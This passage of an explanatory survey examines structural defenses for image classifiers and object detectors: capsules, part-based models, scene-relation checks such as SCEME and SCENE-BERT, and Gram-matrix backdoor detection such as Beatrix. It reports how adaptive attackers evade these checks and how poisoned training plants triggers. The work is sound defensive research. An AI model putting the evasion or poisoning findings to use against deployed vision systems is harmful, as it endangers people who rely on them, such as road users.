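Capsules would be more useful for structural checks if they corresponded to real parts and wholes, but Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 capsule architectures and found no sign that they did. In a working hierarchy, a part capsule should contribute to different wholes in different images. One network with 16 capsules in each intermediate layer recognized shifted, rotated and rescaled digits with 99.2% accuracy. Yet in two of its middle layers, each capsule effectively used fewer than two of the 16 capsules it could route to, so the routing was nearly the same for every image. In the fourth layer, only about six of the 16 capsules were ever active. Routing varied even less on CIFAR-10. A real capsule network might therefore never show the disagreement between eyes and mouth in the example.

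Other work questions whether routing helps. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) found that routing and the part-to-whole matrices can make a network less robust to changes such as shifts and rotations, and that simple convolutional networks did better. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) cites evidence that every routing method proposed by then performed worse than uniform or random routing.

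Capsule networks have not scaled well to large, varied photographs. The best ImageNet accuracy that Mitterreiter and colleagues found for a capsule network was 60.07%, when the best transformers and convolutional networks reached about 90%. Qin and colleagues ran their detector on CIFAR-10 but doubted that the method would suit ImageNet, where it would have to rebuild the whole photograph, including the background, from a capsule that describes one object. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity between complex scenes.

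*Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) attributes the scaling problem partly to the computing resources that repeated routing requires. *Modern GLOM* (2026) describes a design without routing, in which every part predicts its own copy of the whole and parts with similar copies form a group. In principle, a misplaced mouth would stand out because its copy of the whole would not match the eyes' copies.

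Capsules are also still used as components of larger systems. *CapsFake* (2025) uses them to detect images that AI has edited on instruction. The system caught between 91.78% and 100% of fakes that PGD had altered to fool five other detectors. Those figures are weak evidence of how well it would detect fakes altered to fool the capsules themselves, and they don't measure false alarms.

### Classifying an object from its part outlines

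Part-segmentation classifiers learn their parts from human labels, so it is clear what each signal should represent. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023) combined two networks. A segmenter labels each pixel as background or as a part, such as a bird's head. A very small classifier then predicts the class from the part outlines alone.

In the study's bounding-box model, the classifier receives five numbers per part: a confidence score, two coordinates for the center, and the spread in height and width. In the downsampled model, it receives a coarse 4 × 4 map of each part. Both models are about the same size as ResNet-50, the baseline.

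Sitawarin and colleagues trained the two stages together to minimize

L = (1 − w) L_class + w L_parts

The two terms are the errors in the class and in the pixel labels, and w sets their relative importance. They used adversarial training, changing each pixel by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and tested with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, under the same limit. Most of its attacks have full access to the model and follow gradients through both stages. Attacks that first targeted the segmenter and then the whole model were weaker.

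PartImageNet groups its photographs into 11 broad classes, such as quadrupeds and reptiles. On this dataset, the bounding-box model was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on normal images but only slightly more accurate under attack. The table shows the separate effects of adversarial training, architecture and part labels.

| Model | Adversarial training | Part labels | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
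|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | No | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Bounding-box model | No | Yes | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | No | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Bounding-box model | Yes | No | 78.1% | 39.9% |
| Bounding-box model | Yes | Yes | 86.5% | 39.2% |

Without adversarial training, the part-based model had no robustness to these attacks. With it, the part labels improved accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on normal images but not under attack. The architecture alone raised accuracy under attack by about 2 points.

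The extra accuracy on normal images can still be traded for robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues also used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that lets the user adjust the balance between accuracy and robustness. When both models were about 91% accurate on normal images, ResNet-50 was 7.7% accurate under attack and the bounding-box model was 24.1% accurate.

Much of the benefit didn't depend on parts. With labels that outlined only whole objects, the downsampled model reached up to 83.5% accuracy on normal images, compared with 85.6% with part labels and 76.9% with neither. Accuracy under attack was between 39% and 40% in all three cases.

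Position contributed even less. When Sitawarin and colleagues reduced the map of each part to a single number, which removes all information about position, accuracy was 83.9% without an attack and 39.9% under AutoAttack, exactly the same as with the 4 × 4 map. This is probably because the part labels already specify the class. If the segmenter labels a region as a bird's head, the small classifier can identify the class without the head's position.

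Successful attacks often left the shapes of the parts intact but changed the class the network assigned to them. The network might classify a turtle's head as a bird's head and its body as a bird's body. A check that compares the parts with the label would then find no contradiction, although the shapes might still look wrong for a bird.

The segmenter was also easy to attack directly unless it was adversarially trained. Under PGD, its pixel accuracy fell below 10% without this training but stayed above 60% with it. A separate part detector like UnMask's could be just as vulnerable if an attacker targeted it.

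### Rules about which parts touch

ROCK classifies objects partly by how their parts connect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, trained a segmenter on part labels and added rules written by people, such as that a bird's torso should touch its head. For each class, ROCK keeps the largest connected region that the segmenter assigned to each part. It then checks which of these regions touch and computes a score:

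S = Σᵣ Nᵣ mᵣ Pᵣ / Σᵣ Nᵣ

Here mᵣ is 1 if the two parts in rule r touch and 0 otherwise. Pᵣ is the segmenter's total confidence over the pixels of both parts, and Nᵣ is how often the two parts touched in the training images. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

ROCK gives a bird credit when its head touches its torso, so a bird with its head attached to its leg would score lower. But ROCK doesn't check direction, so putting the head at the wrong end of the torso wouldn't change the score. ROCK also always outputs a class and never flags an input as suspicious. A low score for the winning class might be a useful warning, but the tests measured only whether the label was right.

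The attacker in the white-box tests knew the whole defense. The rules provide no gradients because they make yes-or-no decisions, so Li, Wang and colleagues had to design five attacks that avoided or ignored the rules. They also ran AutoAttack with the gradients from the strongest of the five. On 10 classes from PASCAL-Part, with pixel changes of at most 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, ROCK's accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.3%, compared with 2.9% for ResNet-50. With changes of up to 2, ROCK's accuracy fell to 5.7%.

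Adversarial training was again necessary at the more usual limit of 8. With one of its stronger forms, ROCK was 17.3% accurate under AutoAttack on 125 PartImageNet classes, compared with 11.5% for ResNet-50. On normal images, ROCK was 54.5% accurate and ResNet-50 was 52.6% accurate.

An experiment tested each component of ROCK on PASCAL-Part without adversarial training. The last column shows accuracy under the strongest adaptive attack, with a limit of 1.

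| Version | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-object outlines | 82.2% | 14.4% |
| Part outlines, no rules | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| Part outlines, rules with equal weights | 81.1% | 27.5% |
| Full ROCK | 80.7% | 28.2% |

The part labels added 5 percentage points under attack, and the weighted rules added almost 9 more. Unlike the position experiment by Sitawarin and colleagues, this suggests that arrangement helps. But the missing gradients could also explain the gain, because they make ROCK harder to attack effectively. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on ROCK, warn in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that ROCK's robustness may be overestimated for this reason.

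RayS, an attack that needs no gradients, was too weak to show how well ROCK would resist a better attack. On PASCAL-Part, at a perturbation limit of 2, ROCK kept 46.1% accuracy under RayS but only 5.7% under AutoAttack.

### Part labels for all of ImageNet

Until recently, these classifiers were limited to small sets of classes because too few images had part labels. PartImageNet++ provides outlines of the parts in 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours drawing the 406,364 outlines. Li, Liu and colleagues then trained a segmenter on these photographs and used it to label the parts in the rest of the ImageNet training set.

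Their new classifier, MPM, uses the parts only during training. Extra layers learn to predict part outlines from the classifier's activations, which encourages the activations to represent parts. Removing these layers after training leaves an ordinary ResNet-50 that computes the class directly. All three models below were adversarially trained with a limit of 4 and tested against AutoAttack.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Under attack, limit of 4 | Under attack, limit of 8 |
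|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no part labels | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Segment parts, then classify | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| MPM | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

Part labels improved accuracy under these attacks by at most about 1 percentage point. Passing the decision through the parts gave no advantage over using them only in training, and it more than doubled the size of the network. When Li, Liu and colleagues trained MPM with fewer labels, using only the hand-drawn outlines, accuracy at a limit of 4 fell to 33.0%, possibly because the model overfitted to the labeled photographs.

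The data set could also support a detector like UnMask for all 1,000 classes, though many animals would still share the same parts. Even a perfect segmenter would often find too few parts to check how they are arranged, because about 46% of the annotated photographs have only one or two part outlines.

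## Do relations between objects in a scene expose an attack?

Even when a photograph shows only one or two parts of an object, a structural check can use any other objects in the scene, much as UnMask uses the parts of a single object. A stop sign has few parts to check, but it usually stands beside a road, often near a crosswalk or a car. These checks work with an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. If an attack changes one label, the other objects may provide evidence that the label is wrong.

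### A graph of objects that appear together

The simplest version uses a graph of which objects appear together. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) builds this co-occurrence graph from training images, with a node for each class of object. G(i, j) is the number of times classes i and j appear together, and a line connects their nodes if this number exceeds a threshold η. A scene passes the check if every pair of its labels is connected.

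Suppose a photograph shows a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign, and an attack makes the object detector label the crosswalk "boat". The table gives invented figures for 10,000 training images, of which 5,000 contain a person, 2,000 a crosswalk, 1,000 a stop sign and 500 a boat.

| Pair | Scene that contains the pair | Images with both | Expected by chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk, stop sign | Original | 600 | 200 | 0.39 |
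| Person, crosswalk | Original | 1,200 | 1,000 | 0.09 |
| Person, stop sign | Original and attacked | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Person, boat | Attacked | 300 | 250 | 0.05 |
| Boat, stop sign | Attacked | 2 | 50 | −0.38 |

With η = 10, the original scene passes and the attacked one fails, because "boat" and "stop sign" are the only unconnected pair. With η = 0, two photographs, perhaps of a road beside a harbor, are enough to connect them, so the attack passes. A higher threshold catches more attacks but also flags more genuine scenes with rare combinations.

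The missing connection doesn't show whether "boat" or "stop sign" is the false label. The graph also accepts three objects if each pair has appeared together, even if all three never have. Since it contains only labels, it would accept "person", "boat" and "water" even if those objects weren't in the photograph.

Raw counts make common classes look compatible with almost everything. In the example, 300 images contain a person and a boat, although this is little more than chance would produce. The last column corrects for this with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, use to measure how typical a pair of objects is:

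NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i, j) is the share of images that contain both classes, and p(i) and p(j) are the shares that contain each class. The result is 0 for a pair that occurs as often as chance predicts, and it approaches −1 for a pair that never occurs. For the boat and the stop sign, it is log(0.0002 / 0.005) / −log 0.0002, or about −0.38. Gairola and colleagues computed this value for the 80 classes in COCO. Toasters and microwaves are a typical pair, while toasters and cars are an atypical one. No training image contains both a toaster and a giraffe.

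### How SCEME describes a region's surroundings

In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a network to learn relations between objects from activations instead of counting labels. Their system, SCEME, works with Faster R-CNN, a two-stage object detector. The first stage proposes regions that may contain an object, often several for the same object, and the second labels each region. SCEME takes the vector of activations r that Faster R-CNN computes for a region and updates it with information from the rest of the image.

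The update draws on four kinds of relation. Regions that cover the same object should have the same label. Different objects tend to appear together, at certain relative positions and sizes. An object should also fit both the background regions around it and the scene as a whole.

For each region, an attention step weights the other regions according to properties such as their location, size and appearance, then adds them up to form a message. The features of the whole image supply another message. SCEME combines each message with r in a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that controls how much new information enters its memory. In a standard GRU, each number in the updated vector is

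r′ = u r + (1 − u) r̃

The candidate r̃ depends on the message and the old vector, and a reset gate sets how much the old vector influences it. The update gate u, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to keep. If the old value is 2, the candidate is −1 and u is 0.9, the new value is 1.7.

SCEME uses the gate values to describe how the region relates to its surroundings. One GRU handles messages from other regions and another handles messages from the whole scene, and each has an update gate and a reset gate. The region's context profile therefore consists of r and four lists of gate values. During training, Li, Zhu and colleagues randomly removed some of the information in r, which forced the network to rely more on context.

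The last step checks each profile against the predicted label. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, usually badly if the input is unlike its training data. SCEME has one autoencoder per class, trained on profiles from normal images. If an attack causes a stop sign to be labeled "speed limit", SCEME passes the sign's profile to the autoencoder for speed limit signs, which should rebuild it poorly. A large error raises an alarm. Another autoencoder covers the label "background", so SCEME can also check regions where the object detector has found nothing.

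### How much do the relations add?

The tests covered attacks that give an object the wrong label, hide an object, or make the object detector report an object that isn't there. The attacker had full knowledge of Faster R-CNN but did not take SCEME into account. The table gives AUCs for small perturbations confined to one object or background region. "Region features" means SCEME's autoencoders with only r as input. Feature squeezing, the method Tao and colleagues compared with AmI, doesn't check relations between objects.

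| Images | Detector | Wrong label | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Feature squeezing | 0.724 | 0.620 | 0.597 |
| VOC | Co-occurrence graph | 0.675 | – | – |
| VOC | Region features | 0.866 | 0.976 | 0.828 |
| VOC | SCEME | 0.938 | 0.981 | 0.869 |
| COCO | Feature squeezing | 0.681 | 0.682 | 0.578 |
| COCO | Co-occurrence graph | 0.605 | – | – |
| COCO | Region features | 0.901 | 0.976 | 0.810 |
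| COCO | SCEME | 0.959 | 0.984 | 0.886 |

The gate values raised the AUC for detecting wrong labels by 0.072 on VOC and 0.058 on COCO. They barely helped detect hidden objects, which the region features already detected well. SCEME also detected simulated stickers on objects, with AUCs between 0.968 and 0.989. The COCO figures are less general than they look because only 11 of the 80 classes had their own autoencoders.

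The co-occurrence graph did much worse than SCEME. Unlike the one in the boat example, this version combined co-occurrence statistics with the object detector's confidence in each label. It couldn't be used for hidden or invented objects because "background" has no co-occurrence statistics.

It is hard to say how much of SCEME's performance comes from relations between objects. The region features themselves contain some context, because units deep in Faster R-CNN respond to a large part of the image. They also describe the object's appearance, which could explain much of their high AUC. SCEME did well on images with only one object, which suggests that relations between different objects are not essential. On COCO, the AUC for wrong labels was 0.976 with one object, 0.891 with four and 0.965 with six. On VOC, it was 0.927 with one and 0.912 with six.

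Agreement between regions of the same object seems to matter more. SCEME's AUC for wrong labels on VOC was 0.830 when Faster R-CNN proposed one to three regions for the attacked object, and 0.950 when it proposed nine to twelve. Invented objects were also easier to detect when they overlapped a real object. The AUC on VOC rose from 0.748 with no overlap to 0.924 when the two boxes shared 40% to 50% of their combined area. With no overlap, SCEME would have to rely more on whether the invented object suits its surroundings.

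The gate values made the largest difference when false alarms had to be rare. Li, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 attacked stop signs from COCO, all of which Faster R-CNN mislabeled, and measured the share that each method detected.

| False positive rate | Feature squeezing | Region features | SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 0% | 64% | 74% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% | 93% |

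These false positive rates are per region, not per image. If each image had 50 normal regions with independent errors, a rate of 0.1% per region would produce a false alarm on about 5% of images. The real figure is probably lower for the same number of regions, because overlapping regions tend to have similar errors.

### Scenes as sentences

SCEME is built into Faster R-CNN, so changing the object detector means retraining SCEME. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using only the object detector's output. Its check, SCENE-BERT, turns each scene into a sentence in an artificial language. Each word, such as "bus, center left", gives one object's class and its position in a 3 × 3 grid. VOC has 20 classes and needs 180 words, while COCO has 80 classes and needs 720.

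A language model then learns which words belong together. During training, it sees sentences made from the correct labels of normal images with some words masked, and it learns to predict the missing words. To check a new scene, SCENE-BERT masks each word in turn and asks how much confidence the model has in the original word, given all the others. The lowest of these values is the score for the whole image:

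score = minᵢ p(wᵢ | all other words)

SCENE-BERT flags the image if the score falls below a threshold. In the boat example, suppose the model gives "person" a probability of 0.4, "boat" 0.002 and "stop sign" 0.001. The score is the lowest of these, 0.001, which would fall below most thresholds. But the least likely word is the real stop sign, so the score can reveal an attack without identifying the false label.

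Unlike a graph of pairs, the language model can consider the whole combination of objects. On VOC images analyzed with Faster R-CNN, its AUC was 0.88 for wrong labels, 0.74 for hidden objects and 0.88 for invented ones, compared with 0.93, 0.95 and 0.87 for SCEME. SCENE-BERT did about as well with YOLO, another object detector, without retraining. The tests excluded images with only one object because the model would have no other words to use as context.

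For all three kinds of attack on VOC, the check also worked better when the predicted word had to match the object's position as well as its class. Even a coarse grid therefore provides useful evidence of spatial configuration. In Sitawarin and colleagues' part-based classifier, by contrast, removing the positions of the parts made almost no difference.

Crowded scenes make hidden objects harder to detect. On COCO, which averages 7.7 objects per image compared with 2.3 on VOC, SCENE-BERT's AUC for hidden objects was 0.55, slightly better than chance. When a scene has many objects, the sentence describing it usually still looks ordinary after one is removed. Feature squeezing did better on COCO, with an AUC of 0.74 for Faster R-CNN and 0.60 for YOLO.

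SCENE-BERT also misses false labels that suit the scene, such as a bus labeled "car". UnMask had a similar problem with dogs and cats, which share parts rather than surroundings. Yin and colleagues argue that such errors tend to do less harm, because a self-driving car would avoid a bus even after mistaking it for a car. However, a speed limit of 30 misread as 80 could fit the same road and still be dangerous. To catch these errors, a system needs evidence about the object itself, such as a second model's label. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* scores an image by dividing the number of detections on which its two models agree by the total number from either model.

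Using only labels has advantages too. SCENE-BERT caught a bird labeled "boat" and a horse labeled "dining table" that SCEME had missed. Yin and colleagues suspect that SCEME's autoencoders relied too much on the objects' appearance in these cases.

### When the attacker knows about the check

Several of SCEME's developers later tested it against two adaptive attackers in *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021). The white-box attacker knew everything about the object detector and SCEME. The gray-box attacker knew SCEME's design but not its parameters or training data, and used images similar to the training data instead. Attacks could change every pixel in the image by up to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.

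SCEME's threshold was set to flag 10% of normal images. The table shows the share of attempted attacks that both fooled the object detector and escaped SCEME, calculated by multiplying the two published rates.

| Images | Goal of the attack | Ignores SCEME | White-box | Gray-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Wrong label | 19% | 80% | 81% |
| VOC | Hidden object | 30% | 86% | 74% |
| VOC | Invented object | 39% | 66% | 66% |
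| COCO | Wrong label | 11% | 73% | 64% |
| COCO | Hidden object | 11% | 69% | 69% |
| COCO | Invented object | 15% | 57% | 52% |

Against the white-box attacker, SCEME flagged 9.5% of the VOC images in which an object had the wrong label. It flagged 10% of normal images, so at this threshold an alarm was no longer evidence of an attack. SCEME was still somewhat useful on COCO, where it flagged 16% of the successful wrong-label attacks and 24% of those that hid an object. Keeping its parameters secret made little difference to most of the results.

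SCEME made attacks somewhat harder. An attacker who ignored SCEME produced the wrong label in 97.0% of attempts on VOC, compared with 88.6% for the white-box attacker. For invented objects, the rate fell from 90.5% to 68.2%. When the attacker could alter only the target object or region instead of the whole image, combined success on VOC fell from 80% to 59% for wrong labels and from 66% to 33% for invented objects. A sticker on one object might face similar limits, although this test used small perturbations.

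On COCO, attacks also tended to succeed less often as the number of objects in the image rose. Yin and colleagues suggest that more objects are harder to keep consistent with one another. If so, relational checks would work better on busy streets, but such scenes also make it easier to hide an object from SCENE-BERT.

Cai and colleagues tested a co-occurrence graph against an attacker who had only one attempt and couldn't see the system's output, but knew which objects normally appear together in the training data. "White-box" here means that the attacker also had a copy of the object detector. The other detectors in the table were unfamiliar to the attacker. The tests used 500 VOC images with two to six objects each. An attack succeeded if the target object received the label the attacker chose and the full list of labels passed the check.

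| Object detector | Limit of 50, ignores the graph | Limit of 50, informed | Limit of 10, ignores the graph | Limit of 10, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (white-box) | 34.0% | 92.6% | 30.4% | 70.6% |
| RetinaNet | 29.0% | 51.2% | 13.8% | 23.2% |
| Libra R-CNN | 30.0% | 61.6% | 15.6% | 27.4% |
| FoveaBox | 25.4% | 56.8% | 17.8% | 28.2% |

The limits are the largest allowed changes per pixel. A limit of 50 is much larger than the usual 8, and attacks on unfamiliar object detectors succeeded much less often under the tighter limit of 10. This improvement isn't entirely due to the graph, because small perturbations often fail to produce the intended label on an unfamiliar network even without a check. Keeping the object detector secret also helps less if the attacker can try again. At the limit of 10, an informed attacker who could observe the results of up to five earlier attempts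 succeeded on 35.8% to 46.2% of images.

### Scene checks with vision-language models

Newer scene checks often use vision-language models that can answer questions about an image, mainly for driving. They can consider relations that a graph of labels leaves out, such as "carried on" or "printed on". Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, give examples in which every object is familiar but its situation is not: traffic lights on the back of a truck, a stop sign on a billboard, and a full moon that a car could mistake for a traffic light. Their system, SAVANT, treats a scene as anomalous if any pair of objects has a relation that doesn't belong in normal traffic:

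A = 1 if R(oᵢ, oⱼ) ∉ C for some pair of objects, and 0 otherwise

R is the relation between the two objects, and C is the set of normal relations. SAVANT has no explicit list of C and relies on the model's general knowledge. The model first describes the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects, and the weather and lighting, each in a separate answer. It then uses the image and these descriptions to decide whether the scene is anomalous. This raised recall, the share of anomalous scenes detected, by about 18.5 percentage points over simpler prompts.

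SAVANT needs five queries per image, which is too slow for a moving car. Brusnicki and colleagues therefore used its answers, partly corrected by people, to train a smaller model that needs only one query. This model had a recall of 90.8% and an accuracy of 93.8%. The test set is described as "balanced", which suggests that half of its images were anomalous. If so, the false positive rate was about 3%. But the anomalies also included problems with the road surface and the weather, so these figures don't show how well the model detects unusual relations between objects. The test also didn't include adversarial attacks.

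Language models have also caught some attacks on driving systems. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes HUDSON, which uses a language model to check whether a driving scene makes sense. In one case, GPT-4 flagged a scene as implausible because a stop sign had turned into a speed limit sign within a short distance, and it recommended preparing to stop. Other successful defenses relied on how objects moved or on context, such as a stop sign on a highway. A change of label over time could therefore expose a false label that fits the scene in a single photograph.

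Relations can also help correct errors. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) used logical rules to correct misread traffic lights and to infer an obstacle when all the cars ahead slow down and steer away. To save time, they suggest applying the rules only when the vision model is uncertain. That would be risky under attack, because a perturbation can produce a wrong label with high confidence.

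An unusual scene doesn't always call for an alarm, because the car may still respond to it appropriately. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts the right action from the video and compares it with the car's actual movement. On 235 generated clips, the monitor detected 77.3% of inappropriate actions, compared with 53.6% for a model that judged the video in one step, but its false positive rate was 12%, compared with 7.2%.

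### Objects that the detector misses

All these checks work only if the odd object appears in the evidence, but object detectors are worse at finding objects in unusual surroundings. Gairola and colleagues compared models' performance on the same classes of object in typical and atypical contexts, such as a skateboard with a person or with a cat. Across five families of models, scores were 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower in atypical contexts. The gap was smaller but still present in larger models, and more training data did not reduce it.

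*ContextShift* (2026) found that when an object doesn't suit the background, object detectors often fail to propose it at all, rather than reporting it with low confidence. If a detector misses a real stop sign beside an object falsely labeled "boat", a co-occurrence graph has nothing left to contradict the label. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language models also miss obvious objects in unusual scenes, and that they report expected objects that are absent. A model used to check a scene could therefore replace the anomaly it was supposed to detect with an expected object.

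Training can reduce this dependence on context, though so far only slightly in real photographs. Gairola and colleagues pasted objects into training images, favoring combinations that rarely occur. This narrowed the gap by up to 23.0 percentage points on their synthetic test images but by at most 1.6 points on photographs from COCO.

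## Can correlations between internal features expose a backdoor trigger?

The checks on parts and scenes need evidence that people can name, such as a wheel or a stop sign. A backdoor trigger may be a faint pattern that matches no named part and leaves the rest of the image normal. Many trigger detectors therefore check whether a model's unnamed internal features combine as they do in normal images with the same label.

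### Why a trigger might show

Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic sign classifier to output "speed limit" whenever a stop sign has a few pieces of tape on it. The middle layers probably still respond to the red octagon and white letters, as well as to the tape, although the final layer produces the attacker's label. Normal speed limit signs rarely produce that combination of features and label. The trigger can be small or almost invisible, unlike most adversarial patches, because the attacker has already trained the model to respond to it.

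Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, tracked this conflict through four layers of a backdoored ResNet-18. In the first of these layers, images with the trigger had activations much like those of normal images. Deeper in the network, their activations moved away from those of normal images in the target class, but by the last layer the two groups were close together again. A check that uses only the final activations could therefore miss the trigger.

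The detector TED++ measures how close an image's activations are to those of normal images of the predicted class at each layer, and flags the image if the sequence of measurements is unusual. Its detection was nearly perfect with only five normal images per class. But TED++ measures distance, which doesn't show which features are active together. A detector can use a Gram matrix to measure that.

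### Multiplying two features at the same place

Each feature can be active at a normal level even when the combination is odd, as with the hooked beak and webbed feet in the earlier example. A detector has to compare features in pairs to find such combinations.

Suppose a layer has n channels, meaning the activation maps of n units, and each map has m positions. Let Fᵢₖ be the activation of channel i at position k. If activations are never negative, the product FᵢₖFⱼₖ is large only when channels i and j are both active at that position. Adding up the products over all positions gives one entry of the Gram matrix:

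Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ FᵢₖFⱼₖ

The diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ measures how strongly channel i responds across the image, and the off-diagonal entry Gᵢⱼ measures how much channels i and j respond at the same places. Since Gᵢⱼ equals Gⱼᵢ, n channels give n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries. Unlike an ordinary correlation, Gᵢⱼ doesn't subtract each channel's average, so it also rises when both channels become more active everywhere.

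The table gives an example with two channels and three positions.

| Feature map | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | G₁₁ | G₂₂ | G₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Positions shuffled, both channels together | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Only channel 2 rearranged | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

In the original, G₁₂ is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 2. Shuffling both channels in the same way only changes the order in which the products are added, so every entry stays the same. Rearranging one channel alone changes which activations are multiplied together, and G₁₂ rises to 6.

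The same holds for a layer of any size. If F is the whole table of activations, with a row for each channel, then G = FFᵀ, where Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns exchanged. Shuffling the positions multiplies F by a permutation matrix P, for which PPᵀ is the identity matrix, so

(FP)(FP)ᵀ = FPPᵀFᵀ = FFᵀ

A Gram matrix records which features are active together at the same place, but not where that place is or how the parts are arranged.

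### What the Gram matrix keeps and loses

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, chose the Gram matrix because it ignores where features occur in an image. A patch of gravel is the same texture wherever each pebble lies. They started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices in several layers of VGG-19 matched those of a source image. The results closely resembled natural textures. When the source image showed an object or scene, the result kept local detail but lost the overall arrangement. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) also describes this loss.

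Each unit in a feature map responds to a window of pixels, so shuffling the map differs from shuffling the image. If a window is large enough to contain both eyes and a mouth, some unit may respond only to their correct arrangement, and a Gram matrix would include its activity. Gatys and colleagues found that adding deeper layers preserved detail over larger regions. But Berger and Memisevic (2016), in *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation*, found that the generated images stayed mostly unstructured even with a layer whose windows covered the whole image.

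The correlations also carry some information about position near the image's edges. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box near the bottom left corner of one source image reappeared near the same corner in the generated versions. Some of VGG-19's feature maps were active only along the image's border, perhaps because the network pads the border with zeros.

Losing the arrangement reduced recognition accuracy only slightly. A simple classifier that used only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer had the correct ImageNet class among its five best guesses for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. This fits the BagNet results, which also showed that classifying ImageNet images requires little information about arrangement.

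Berger and Memisevic restored some of the missing information by shifting one map before multiplying. In the table above, multiplying each value of channel 1 by the value of channel 2 one position to its right gives 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 6 for the original and 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 for the shuffled version. The shifted matrix depends on the distance and direction between features, somewhat like the springs in pictorial structures. The images they generated from a photograph of a face using this method kept the eyes aligned and the chin below the mouth. A detector using shifted matrices could in principle detect a misplaced mouth, but Berger and Memisevic used them only to generate and repair images.

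### How Beatrix scores an image

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses Gram matrices to detect backdoor triggers. Other researchers had already used them to detect distribution shift. In this setting, the attacker has poisoned the training data. The defender has full access to the suspicious model, including its activations, and a small set of normal images for each class.

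Beatrix first computes Gram matrices from one layer, using several powers p of the activations:

Gᵢⱼ⁽ᵖ⁾ = (Σₖ FᵢₖᵖFⱼₖᵖ)^(1/p)

Higher powers give more weight to strong activations. Suppose the product of two channels is 4 at a single position in one image, and 1 at each of four positions in another. With p = 1, both images have an entry of 4. With p = 2, the first entry is still 4, but the second is 2, the square root of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. This could help reveal a small trigger that activates a few positions strongly. Ma and colleagues initially used powers up to 9, but found that detection hardly improved beyond 4. For a layer with 512 channels, four powers give 525,312 numbers per image.

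Beatrix then learns the normal range of each number for each class. It computes the median over the class's normal images and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. The normal range extends 10 MADs on either side of the median. If five images give 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the median is 100 and the MAD is 1, so the range is 90 to 110. If the last image secretly contains a trigger and gives 132, the median and MAD don't change, but the standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 13.

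When a new image arrives, Beatrix uses the ranges for its predicted class. A number within its range adds nothing to the score. A number s outside the range adds

(s − max) / max if it is too high, or (min − s) / min if it is too low,

where min and max are the ends of the range. A value of 132 would therefore add 22/110, or 0.2. The final score is the average over all the numbers.

To set the threshold, Beatrix repeatedly holds out some of the normal images, learns the ranges from the rest and scores the held-out ones. Setting the threshold above 95% of these scores should give a false positive rate of about 5%.

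Like the anomaly score A(x), this score depends on the predicted label. For simplicity, it also treats the numbers as independent, although each number off the diagonal describes a pair of channels. An odd combination of three features could go undetected if each pair had a normal value.

### Triggers that change with every image

Earlier detectors often relied on the trigger working in any image. STRIP blends the input with other images and treats an unchanged label as a sign of a trigger. SentiNet cuts out the region that most affects the label and pastes it onto other images. SCAn looks for two groups of activations within a class, but assumes both are Gaussian with the same spread.

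The main test of Beatrix used an attack in which a second network generates a different trigger for each image. These triggers changed the label in at least 98.5% of cases on four image datasets, but a trigger made for one image rarely worked on another. This undermines STRIP and SentiNet, which depend on a trigger still working when it is combined with other images.

The table gives F1 scores for flagging individual images with triggers in two datasets, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that have a trigger. Each dataset had 4,000 test images, half of them with triggers.

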